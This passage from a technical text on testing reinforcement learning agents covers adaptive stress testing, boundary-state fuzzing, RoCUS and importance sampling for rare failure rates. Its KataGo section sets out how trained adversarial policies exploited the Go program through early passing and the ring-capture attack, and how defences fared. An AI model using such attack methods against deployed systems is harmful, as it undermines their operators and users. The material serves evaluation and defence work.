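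An even spread also distorts frequency, just as drawing evenly from all conceivable states does. If the auditor runs 100 warehouse episodes from each of the three kinds of start, the robot will fail in an average of 51 of the 300 episodes, or 17%, compared with 0.06% in use.

Spreading the episodes evenly over other categories can have the opposite effect. If the explorer gives equal chances to 1,000 floor squares and only one is wet, ten clips have a 1% chance of including a start on the wet square. Someone has to choose the categories, and an auditor who has not thought of wet floors as a category may be no more likely to see one than with random episodes.

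The auditor can correct the 17% by weighting each kind of start by its known share in use, but can't do the same for REACT's ten trajectories. The algorithm kept them because of how they turned out, and nobody knows what share of ordinary operation each one represents. If three of the ten end in failure, the auditor can investigate those three but can't estimate how often such failures happen in use.

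## Edge cases and the search for failures

REACT searches for varied behaviour, and any failures it finds are a by-product. A *failure search* instead chooses episodes to reach a failure as quickly as possible, regardless of how often that failure occurs. Testers often call the results edge cases, a term with several meanings.

### Four meanings of "edge case"

An edge case is a situation outside ordinary operation. It may be outside because it is rare, harmful, unfamiliar to the policy or deliberately constructed, and none of these properties implies the others. Each of these warehouse situations has only one of them:

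- *Rare.* The power fails once in five years. The developers simulated thousands of power cuts during training, and the robot stops safely.
- *Harmful.* The robot scrapes the same tight corner on one trip in ten, just as it did throughout training.
- *Unfamiliar.* The owner repaints every shelf after training, so the cameras now record images unlike any the robot trained on. It drives as well as before.
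- *Constructed.* A tester carries the robot to the head of a clear, dry aisle to film it making its commonest trip.

The C start, with a partly blocked aisle and a wet floor, is both rare and harmful. Whether it is unfamiliar depends on the training, and it is constructed if a tester wets the floor on purpose.

Each property also needs different evidence. The auditor needs a representative sample or a record of how often a situation occurs to show that it is rare, and a definition of failure and some episodes to show that it is harmful. To show that it is unfamiliar, the auditor has to compare it with the training data. If the situation was constructed, the auditor has to look for a plausible cause in real use, as with the altered starts discussed earlier. That cause may be a person who wants the policy to fail.

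### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, turn this search into a second reinforcement learning problem. The system under test stays fixed, and a new agent controls the *disturbances*, which are the random events in the environment, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles. The new agent's reward has three parts:

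- At each step, it receives log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability of the disturbance x it chose in state s.
- If the episode ends in failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the episode ends without a failure, it loses d, the *miss distance*, which measures how close the episode came to one.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing episode with the highest total reward is also the most probable. Suppose the warehouse robot hits a shelf if its wheels slip three times in a row, or if they slip once just as a worker steps into the aisle. A slip has a probability of 0.01 and the worker's step has a probability of 0.001. Three slips give a total reward of 3 × (−4.6) = −13.8, while one slip and the worker's step give −4.6 − 6.9 = −11.5. The agent will therefore learn to make the wheels slip once as the worker steps into the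 aisle.

The bonus has to be large enough that a collision scores higher than an uneventful trip. If it were zero and an uneventful trip had a miss distance of 5, that trip would score about −5 and beat both collisions, ignoring the ordinary steps, which add about the same penalty in every case. The agent would then learn to leave the robot alone. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that rewarding likely disturbances can steer a search away from failures in this way. The risk is greatest when nobody can supply a useful miss distance, because then all unsuccessful attempts look equally bad. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores the states it has reached and returns to them to explore further. It found failures in simulated encounters between a car and a pedestrian where other reinforcement learning methods could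 not.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only the compiled program and could not see its internal state. Their agent therefore chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and it could return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds from the start. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and runs more simulations from the branches that have scored well. The method requires no knowledge of how the tested system works, so it can also test a neural network policy.

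Lee and colleagues defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Tree search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Given the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found none.

Some of these failures had a recognisable cause. In several two-aircraft encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was already below the other when it began. In some three-aircraft encounters, the system's pairwise coordination sent all three aircraft conflicting messages, and they converged without separating vertically. The developers already knew of the coordination problem, which is some evidence that the search finds faults that matter to engineers.

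In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and it needed less computation.

### Boundary states, fuzzing and generated states

Another approach is to search for the last moment when the policy could still avoid a failure. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) defines a *bad state* as one from which every possible policy will end in an unsafe state. A *boundary state* is not bad itself, but at least one action there can lead to a bad state. If the warehouse robot is skidding toward a shelf and nothing can stop it, it is in a bad state. It was in a boundary state just before it drove onto the wet floor.

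Their method, which they applied to agents playing Super Mario Bros., has four steps:

1. A depth-first search tries actions until it either completes the task or reaches an unsafe state. When it reaches an unsafe state, it backs up and tries something else. The route that finally succeeds becomes the *reference trace*, and the points on it where the search had to back up are the boundary states.
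2. The tester replays the reference actions up to a boundary state, or to a point slightly before or after it, and hands control to the agent. The agent fails the test if it reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps. The tester repeats each test and records how often the agent fails.
3. An evolutionary algorithm, similar to REACT's, creates new action sequences from the reference trace. It favours sequences that earn high rewards and cover many states. This is a form of *fuzzing*, the software-testing practice of generating large numbers of unusual inputs.
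4. The tester uses the resulting *fuzz traces* to bring the agent to many different states, then compares the agent's average reward from each state with the average reward of continuing the fuzz trace.

The search has to repeat each action because the same action can have several results. To have a 90% chance of seeing a result with probability 0.1, it has to try every action 22 times in every state, by the same calculation as for seeing at least one failure in random episodes. If a wheel slips only 1% of the time, each action needs 230 attempts, so finding boundary states that depend on rare events can take a very large number of attempts.

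Tappler and colleagues can also test combinations of actions near a boundary. They go back k steps and try every sequence of k actions before giving the agent control. With five actions and k = 3, each boundary state requires 125 tests.

The safety tests are limited to boundary states along one successful route. An agent that takes a different route may never come near them, and may face dangers that the reference trace avoids. The fuzz traces cover more of the state space, but they test whether the agent earns as much reward as it could, not whether it is safe.

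Stress testing and boundary testing reach states by acting in the environment, but a tester can also generate states directly. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2020) trains a generative model on the images an agent sees. The model represents each image as a short list of numbers, and an optimiser adjusts those numbers until the resulting image maximises a chosen quantity. For example, the tester can look for an image where the agent predicts a very low return, or one where it rates a particular action as essential. This method suits agents with cameras, whose states are hard to specify by hand. The result is an image rather than an episode. It shows how the agent evaluates a situation, but the situation may not be possible in the environment.

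### Trained opponents: the attacks on KataGo

In a game, the disturbances come from the other player, so a tester can search for failures by training an opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself, whereas the adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. The researchers trained it only on its own moves from these games, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's weights.

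The first adversary played against KataGo without lookahead search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

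They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a different fault. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It cost about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it also beat the unpatched program with search switched on:

| Positions KataGo examines per move ("visits") | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
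| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. The last two rates come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but other tests also showed that more search made KataGo harder to beat.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing better Go overall. People can exploit this weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

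The usual ways of choosing episodes would probably not have revealed this fault. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the fault. KataGo's estimates also gave little warning, because in the games it lost they typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a later network that examined only 32 positions per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network examining 4,096 positions per move.

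Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was a later version of KataGo, from May 2024, with more of this training on ring positions. The second repeated the cycle of attack and defence nine times. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently.

| Defence | Result against known attacks | Wins for an adversary trained to beat the defence (65,536 visits) |
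|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | Resists the original adversary | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Loses a low single-digit percentage of games | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Loses 2.5% to the original adversary (512 visits) | 78% |

All three new adversaries still used a ring, although its size, its shape and the stones inside it varied. People find the variants equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring. In this attack, an earlier KataGo network needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops the network from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but was less effective when KataGo searched more.

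The defences did make attacks more resource-intensive. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. However, defending against one fixed attack was much easier than defending against an attacker that can adapt.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines a conventional network with a transformer and reports that the success rate of an existing ring adversary fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. This improvement may not extend to new attacks. In tests by Tseng and colleagues, programs that had almost eliminated losses to known attacks still lost often to new ones.

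Training an adversary is slow, and the attack on KataGo also relied on tree search, which requires a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computation and trains nothing. It uses quality-diversity search, which keeps a varied collection of high-scoring candidates, to find settings in which policies for multi-agent games do badly. With language-model agents, another language model can act as the adversary.

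### RoCUS: plausible scenarios that show a chosen behaviour

A search that only maximises harm may return scenarios that are unlikely to occur where the policy will be used. In *RoCUS*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020) give the example of a self-driving car that swerves very badly when it meets a farm animal at 60 mph. If the car will operate only in New York City, its developers would learn more from a milder swerve at low speed when a pedestrian steps toward the car.

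RoCUS (Robot Controller Understanding via Sampling) draws scenarios that are both likely in use and strong examples of a behaviour chosen by the user. The behaviour need not be a failure. It can be jerky motion, a small distance from obstacles or a commute that takes an hour. The chance of drawing scenario t is proportional to

P(t) × L(t),

where P(t) is the scenario's probability in use and L(t) measures how well the resulting behaviour fits the request. If the user wants a particular value b* of a behaviour b, then

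L(t) = exp(−(b(t) − b*)² / 2σ²).

A user who wants the behaviour to be as extreme as possible has no target value to give. RoCUS therefore measures b in standard deviations above its average, converts this to a score β between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, and uses 1 as the target. The user sets σ indirectly by choosing roughly what share of ordinary episodes should count as close to the target.

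To draw samples, the algorithm repeatedly makes a small random change to the current scenario and runs the robot in the new one. If the product P × L rises, the algorithm moves to the new scenario. If the product falls to a third of its previous value, for example, the algorithm moves with a probability of one third. This rule applies when a change and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed. Over many steps, the algorithm spends time in each scenario in proportion to that scenario's product.

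The following invented version of the New York example uses σ = 0.125. RoCUS would set σ to about this value if the user asked for the most extreme 10% of episodes and swerve severity followed a bell curve.

| What the car meets | Share of episodes | Swerve, in standard deviations above average | Share of RoCUS samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 99% | 0 | 5% |
| A pedestrian stepping out | 1% | 2 | 95% |
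| A farm animal | 1 in a million | 5 | about 1 in 7,000 |

If developers searched for a car's worst swerve in New York, they would always find it avoiding a farm animal, and if they sampled its drives at random, they would nearly always see ordinary driving. RoCUS mostly shows the car swerving to avoid a pedestrian, which gives developers a better idea of how and when it swerves there.

This is less suitable for an auditor who worries about rare disasters. Because β cannot exceed 1, extreme severity adds little to a scenario's chances. The farm animal's L is only about 1.6 times the pedestrian's, and it would hardly change if the swerve were a hundred times worse, so severity cannot make up for the animal's rarity. An adversary described in *Policy Validation* makes the exchange explicit. At each step, it receives

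−R + λ log T,

where R is the tested policy's reward, T is the probability of the next state the adversary chose, and λ is a number set by the tester. With λ = 0, only harm counts. With λ = 1, a trajectory that is ten times less likely has to cost the policy 2.3 more units of reward to be equally attractive, and there is no cap on severity. Adaptive stress testing follows yet another rule. It treats all failures as equally bad, so a minor collision that is slightly more likely than a fatal one ranks above it.

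RoCUS and adaptive stress testing both need a model of how likely each scenario or disturbance is. In the example of the swerving car, the same software would produce quite different samples for a farming district, where those likelihoods differ.

### What a found failure shows

Finding a failure proves that the policy can fail under the conditions of the test. Anyone can check the failure if the simulator can replay its random seeds. The proof applies to the real system only if the test used that system, as with KataGo, or if the failure also happens outside the simulator.

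A tester can often find the cause of a failure by changing one thing and running the episode again. If the warehouse robot crashes at a C start but not after someone dries the floor, the wet floor contributed. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on a ring position and on a nearly identical position where changing one stone had broken the ring. They found strong differences in a few channels of one layer, and training on ring positions had changed the same channels.

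Finding the immediate cause does not always explain why the fault exists. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn to judge groups of stones by a local rule that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues' transformer had the same weakness, which counts against that explanation. The researchers now suspect that training by self-play causes the weakness. Lee and colleagues seldom found a single cause in the aircraft tests, because most near-collisions required an unlucky combination of turns, climbs and delays.

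Finding a failure does not show how often failures occur. The search for ACAS X failures succeeded in 18% of two-aircraft encounters, but a later prototype had a near-collision in about 0.017% of nearly six million simulated encounters drawn from the same model of air traffic. The search's success rate was about a thousand times higher because the search algorithm selected the pilots' actions. That rate also rose with computing time, which does not affect a real failure rate. Testers can sometimes recover the true rate by reweighting the results, but they have to know how much the search changed the odds.

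The probability of the most likely failure isn't the failure rate either. Suppose the robot whose wheels have a 1% chance of slipping at each of 500 steps drops its load if they slip three or more times. Each failing trajectory with exactly three slips has a probability of 0.01³ × 0.99⁴⁹⁷, or about 7 in a billion, and no failing trajectory is more likely. The robot still fails in 88% of episodes, because there are more than 20 million ways to place three slips and many more ways to place a larger number. *Policy Validation* suggests that testers can feel more confident in a policy if its most likely failure is extremely implausible. That is reasonable if the events in that failure are bizarre, but a tiny probability alone may only mean that the episode was long.

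When a search finds a failure, developers commonly object that the situation is unreachable, that it is implausible, or that no policy could have avoided the failure.

The first objection applies most clearly to generated and hand-edited states. Wang and colleagues discuss a different attack on KataGo, where the attacker adds two stones to the board. The result implies that KataGo had just chosen a poor move, so that position may never arise in a real game. Their own adversary can only place stones and pass, like any player, so every position it reaches follows from KataGo's own moves. Testers can meet the objection in the same way, by limiting the search to real starting states and events that the environment can produce. They also need to check the starting states. In one near-collision, the aircraft began in such an odd arrangement that Lee and colleagues could not tell how it would have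 arisen.

Scoring cases by likelihood helps answer the objection that they are implausible, but the scores are only as accurate as the probability model. In some of the aircraft failures, one aircraft suddenly accelerated vertically toward another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judge this even rarer than their model predicted, because real pilots receive earlier traffic warnings that the simulator left out. Underestimating a failure's likelihood would be worse, because a search that favours likely events could then overlook a common danger.

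Likelihood is also the wrong test when someone wants the policy to fail. Before 2022, the chance of a ring attack in an ordinary game was close to zero, but it stopped being negligible once people could read how to do it. An auditor of a warehouse robot has to decide whether a dangerous arrangement of boxes could only happen by accident or whether a bored or resentful worker might set it up.

A tester can find out whether a failure was avoidable by putting a competent reference policy in the same situation. Tappler and colleagues rule out unavoidable failures by not testing agents in bad states, where every choice leads to failure. In Go, the reference can be a person. Tseng and colleagues count a losing blunder by KataGo as a weakness if a human would not make it, and the blunders caused by ring attacks clearly meet that standard.

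Lee and colleagues use a differential version of stress testing to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. They run the two systems in parallel simulators that start with the same random seeds. The search earns a reward for a near-collision in one system and a penalty for a near-collision in the other. They searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best trajectories from each encounter. They found 28 near-collisions for ACAS X that TCAS avoided, from 10 different starts, and 39 for TCAS that ACAS X avoided, from 22 starts. In several of the cases where only ACAS X failed, TCAS had warned the pilots earlier.

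Such a comparison shows that the failure was avoidable, but it is biased in favor of the reference policy. Once the two systems give different advice, the aircraft follow different paths and the same seed can produce different disturbances. The search then chooses seeds that are unlucky for the tested system and lucky for the reference policy. Rerunning both systems from the same point with fresh random seeds would test whether the reference policy is better in that situation.

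If the reference policy fails too, the tester has learned little, because a better policy may exist. An earlier action might also have prevented the failure, as with the robot that is already skidding. Even an avoidable failure may result from a tradeoff. ACAS X warns late partly because earlier warnings, though they would prevent some near-collisions, would cause more false alarms.

### When a search finds nothing

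Lee and colleagues' algorithm found no near-collision in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters. They could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible from those starting conditions or whether the algorithm had missed it.

The rule of three applies only to independent random draws from the stated distribution, so it gives no bound on the failure rate when a search produces three thousand episodes without a failure. Those episodes may all come from the same small region where the policy does not fail.

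The Go experiments show that an unsuccessful search for failures can make a policy look more robust than it is. After the patch against early passing, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the old adversary. A new adversary then won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries in three of the rounds did relatively poorly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat, which suggested that those versions were robust. The final adversary then beat all three versions, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these versions had been no stronger than the final one and that the adversaries trained against them had got stuck during training.

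An unsuccessful search is better evidence if the auditor knows how good the search is. The auditor can test this by planting a fault, such as making a warehouse robot ignore boxes in one particular aisle, and seeing whether the search finds it and how long it takes. The result applies only to faults similar to the planted one. The auditor should also run the search several times from different starting points and let it adapt to the current version of the policy, since an attack that worked on the last version may fail for superficial reasons.

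The result is then best reported with the amount of computing power used in the search. Tseng and colleagues use the computing power needed to train a successful adversary as one measure of robustness. By this measure, the nine-round version of KataGo was harder to beat than the original at high search settings, though it could still lose. "We found no failure after a search that used a quarter of the computing power spent on training the policy" is much more informative than "we found no failure", but it doesn't show how the policy would fare against an attacker with a better method or more money.

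## Estimating how often rare failures occur

A search for failures may crash the robot in half of its episodes, but that share depends on the search as much as on the robot. An auditor can still use importance sampling to estimate the true failure rate from a sample full of dangerous episodes, provided that the episodes were drawn at random with known probabilities.

### Weighting each outcome

Let P(x) be the probability of a starting condition x in real use, and f(x) the chance that an episode from x fails. The auditor draws the starts from a different distribution, the *proposal distribution* q(x), which favours dangerous ones. Each episode then gets a weight

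W = P(x) / q(x).

If the proposal makes C starts 400 times as common as they are in use, each C failure counts as 1/400 of a failure. The estimated failure probability is the average of the weighted outcomes,

p̂ = (1/n) Σ Wᵢcᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if episode i failed and 0 if it did not.

To see that this is unbiased, take the expected contribution of a single episode. The auditor draws x with probability q(x), the episode fails with probability f(x), and a failure counts for P(x)/q(x), so the expectation is

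Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × f(x) = Σ P(x) f(x) = p.

The proposal q(x) cancels out of the estimate's expected value, so its choice affects how much the estimates vary between audits but not the value they centre on. This holds only if q(x) is above zero wherever P(x)f(x) is. An auditor can therefore leave out A starts, which never fail, but must give every start that can fail some chance of being sampled.

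To compute the weights, the auditor must also know the ratio of the two probabilities. Nobody can reweight the results of REACT or of the adversaries trained against KataGo, because that ratio is unknown for both.

### The best proposal for a partly random outcome

The estimate varies least when the average squared contribution,

E[(Wc)²] = Σ P(x)² f(x) / q(x),

is as small as possible. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a lower limit for this sum, because

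(Σ P(x)√f(x))² ≤ (Σ P(x)² f(x) / q(x)) × (Σ q(x)),

and the q(x) sum to 1. The two sides are equal when q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x), so this is the best proposal. Uesato and colleagues give this result for testers who control the start of an episode but not the luck that follows.

If the start fully determined the outcome, f would always be 0 or 1 and the square root would change nothing. The best proposal would then draw only failing starts, in their true proportions. Every episode would fail and carry a weight of p, so a single episode would give the exact answer. But building this proposal requires already knowing p and every failing case, as Cohen (2026) points out in *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*.

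For the warehouse robot, the best proposal is as follows.

| Start | Share in use, P | Chance of failure, f | P × √f | Share of test episodes, q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 58.6% | 0.0171 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.00071 | 41.4% | 0.0024 |

Suppose the auditor runs 710 episodes. On average 416 are B starts, of which about 4.2 fail, and 294 are C starts, of which 147 fail. The weighted total is 4.2 × 0.0171 + 147 × 0.0024, or about 0.426, and dividing by 710 gives 0.0006.

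The smallest possible average squared contribution is 0.001707², or 2.91 × 10⁻⁶. Subtracting p² leaves a variance of 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ per episode, which is 7.1 times p². A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires 7.1/0.1², or about 710 episodes, compared with about 166,600 for random sampling. At the pace of the robot station described earlier, importance sampling would reduce testing from more than fifteen months to two days.

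B starts get more than half of the episodes, though they cause only a sixth of the failures, because only one B episode in a hundred fails. B's part of the estimate therefore depends on a handful of failures, and one more or less changes it noticeably. Without the square root, the proposal would give B starts a sixth of the episodes, and the auditor would need about 1,730 episodes in total. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), on language models, states the best proposal without the square root, but that form is optimal only when the input determines the outcome.

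The best proposal for finding a failure uses only C starts, where a failure takes two attempts on average. But the weighted estimate from C starts alone is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, which misses the failures from B. Cohen draws the same contrast between finding and estimating for whole trajectories. The most probable failing trajectory is the easiest to find, but an estimate also has to cover the less probable ones, which together may hold most of the failure probability, as in the example of the slipping wheels.

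### A precise estimate of the wrong number

The calculation so far used the true failure chances, which an auditor doesn't have. In practice the auditor uses a *failure predictor*, a model that estimates f(x) for each start, and draws starts in proportion to P(x) times the square root of that estimate. Overestimating every chance tenfold doesn't affect the audit, since only the ratios matter. But if the predictor wrongly gives a start no chance of failure, the auditor never draws that start, and the estimated failure rate can be far too low.

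Suppose the predictor is right about A and B but wrongly classifies C as safe. Every test episode is then a B start with a weight of 0.01. After 9,900 episodes, about 99 have failed, and the estimate is 0.01 × 99/9,900 = 0.0001. Its relative standard error is 10%, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.00008 to 0.00012. The true rate is 0.0006, but more episodes would only narrow the interval around 0.0001.

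The usual check on the weights does not catch this. The *effective sample size*,

(Σ Wᵢ)² / Σ Wᵢ²,

shows how many equally weighted episodes would be as informative as the weighted ones, by a rough measure. In the faulty audit all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is the full 9,900. Under the best proposal the weights are uneven, and 710 episodes have an effective size of about 500. The faulty proposal scores better.

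A very small chance of drawing C is hardly safer than none. If the proposal picks a C start once in 100,000 episodes, the estimate is unbiased again, and each C failure has a weight of 100. In 9,900 episodes, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing no C failure and reporting about 0.0001. If one does occur, the estimate jumps to about 0.01, seventeen times the true rate. Only the average over many audits matches the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), also on language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

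Owen's lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (2018) warn that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also produce infinite variance. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) restrict their proposals so that the variance is always finite, but note that this does not guarantee a stable estimate from a fixed number of samples. The proposal that draws C once in 100,000 episodes also has finite variance. Their method first searches for the regions where failures occur and then fits the proposal to them.

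### Mixing in ordinary episodes

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed drawing a share δ of the episodes from the original distribution and the rest from the targeted one:

q′(x) = (1 − δ) q(x) + δ P(x).

Since q′(x) is never less than δP(x), no weight can exceed 1/δ. With a tenth of the episodes drawn at random, the largest possible weight is 10. The auditor computes every weight from the mixed probability q′, regardless of which part of the mixture produced the episode.

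The table shows how many episodes the warehouse audit needs for a 10% relative standard error, with a perfect predictor and with one that misses C.

| Proposal | Perfect predictor | Predictor that misses C |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor only | 710 | Never reaches the true rate |
| 10% drawn from the original distribution | 800 | 1.4 million |
| 50% drawn from the original distribution | 1,500 | 280,000 |
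| 10% spread evenly over A, B and C | 740 | 4,400 |
| Random episodes only | 167,000 | 167,000 |

A small defensive share adds little to the number of episodes needed when the predictor is good. When the predictor is bad, the mixture makes the estimate correct in the long run, but it can require up to about 1/δ times as many episodes as random sampling alone. It also does little to help a small audit. With δ at 10%, an audit of 800 episodes has only a 4% chance of including a C failure, so the estimated rate will probably still be near 0.0001.

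Spreading the defensive share evenly over the kinds of start works far better here, because C then gets at least one episode in thirty. But the auditor must have thought of wet floors as a separate category, and the weights can now reach 30 for A starts. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) applies a similar idea to continuous conditions. During learning, it mixes a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, into its proposal to reach failure regions that the learned part has not yet found.

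### Approaching a failure through near misses

The auditor can find a proposal with the *cross-entropy method*, which fits one in stages. The auditor first chooses a family of distributions with adjustable settings, such as bell curves over the position of a box and the slipperiness of the floor. They then run a batch of episodes, keep those that came closest to a failure, and adjust the settings to make such episodes more likely. Each new batch comes closer to failure. Once many episodes fail, the auditor runs a last batch and applies the usual weights to estimate the failure rate.

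*Multilevel splitting* breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose the warehouse robot comes within 50 centimetres of an obstacle in a tenth of its episodes, within 20 centimetres in a tenth of those, and makes contact in 6% of the episodes that get that close. Its collision probability is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.0006.

The auditor estimates the factors one at a time. After the first batch, they keep the episodes that came within 50 centimetres and make many slightly altered copies of them, discarding any copy that no longer comes that close. The remaining copies form the sample for the next level. If the episodes at each level were independent, about 10,000 in total would give a relative standard error of 10%. More are needed in practice because the copies resemble the episodes they came from. Corso and colleagues note that splitting does not require choosing a family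 of distributions and works better than the cross-entropy method when many quantities can vary.

Several driving studies have used splitting. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024), for example, estimates how often a simulated car breaks a formally stated traffic rule while changing lanes around an obstacle. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that consulted people in the industry, practitioners already use such techniques but find them hard to apply when scenarios have many dimensions.

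Both methods can concentrate on the failures they approach first. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that the cross-entropy estimate becomes less stable when failures lie in several separate regions. If the warehouse robot passes boxes closely on dry floors, the early runs that come closest to failure will nearly all be B starts, so later batches will contain more B starts. C starts may disappear from the sample before any of them fails.

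They also need a graded score such as a distance. If the auditor records only whether the robot failed, and it fails once in 100,000 episodes, the first batch will contain no failures and the auditor won't know how to adjust the search.

### Learning from earlier versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, got around this by using records that developers of reinforcement learning agents usually already have. An agent fails far more often early in training than at the end. They trained a predictor on the starts and outcomes of the agent's training runs. Its inputs also included how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions. They excluded data from the very beginning of training, when the agent fails most often.

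They tested the approach on two simulated agents. One drove a racing car, where the start was the shape of the track and hitting a wall counted as a failure. The other kept a humanoid body standing, where the start was a pose and a fall counted as a failure. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the median humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once, a tester would need to run more random episodes than were used to train it.

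To search for failures, they drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses from the original distribution, ran the agent only on the one the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they drew a start from the original distribution and accepted it with probability √f(x), using the predicted f. If the predictor is right, accepted starts follow the best proposal. In the warehouse, this procedure would reject every A start, accept a tenth of B starts and accept 71% of C starts. It would need about 416,000 candidates to get 710 episodes, which is practical only because running the predictor takes much less time than running the agent.

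| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random episodes to find a failure (median) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes with the predictor (median) | 5 | 33 |
| Median speed-up | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Random episodes to estimate the rate | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction | 14 times | 34 times |

The rate-estimation rows give the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. The predictor reduces the number of episodes much less here than when finding one failure, because an estimate has to cover all the ways the agent fails. Finding a humanoid failure took 77 hours with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train it.

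A simpler alternative is to rerun the agent from every start that led to a failure during training. For the median humanoid agent, this method needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found none for one of the five agents, since an agent can learn to handle the poses it fell from in training and still fall from others.

Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. Using the predictor, they soon found the weak versions, and the version they chose was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability rose and fell during training, so picking the last version would not have been a good substitute.

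This method assumes that early and final agents fail in related ways, though not necessarily equally often. If the early warehouse robot fails twice as often as the final one from every kind of start, the predictor's ratios are still right, and so is the proposal. But training can also introduce a fault. Suppose early versions brake on any floor, while the final version has learned to save time by not braking when the floor is wet. The records would then show C starts as fairly safe, and the audit would go wrong in the way described above.

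The assumption held well enough in the two experiments. Uesato and colleagues measured the true failure rates with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones, and the predictor's estimates came close to them. If the predictor had missed a large group of failures, its estimates would have been further off. An auditor who needs importance sampling can't run enough random episodes to make the same check.

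They suggest some protections. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate danger, which is the safer error, and the humanoid predictor predicted higher failure chances for poses unlike any it had seen. A tester can also run random episodes alongside the targeted ones and use the random estimate if it contains several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes, but it offers little protection when failures are very rare. In the humanoid test, 15,000 random episodes run alongside the 15,000 targeted ones would contain 0.14 failures on average, so the tester would nearly always use the targeted estimate.

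### Choosing the disturbances at every step

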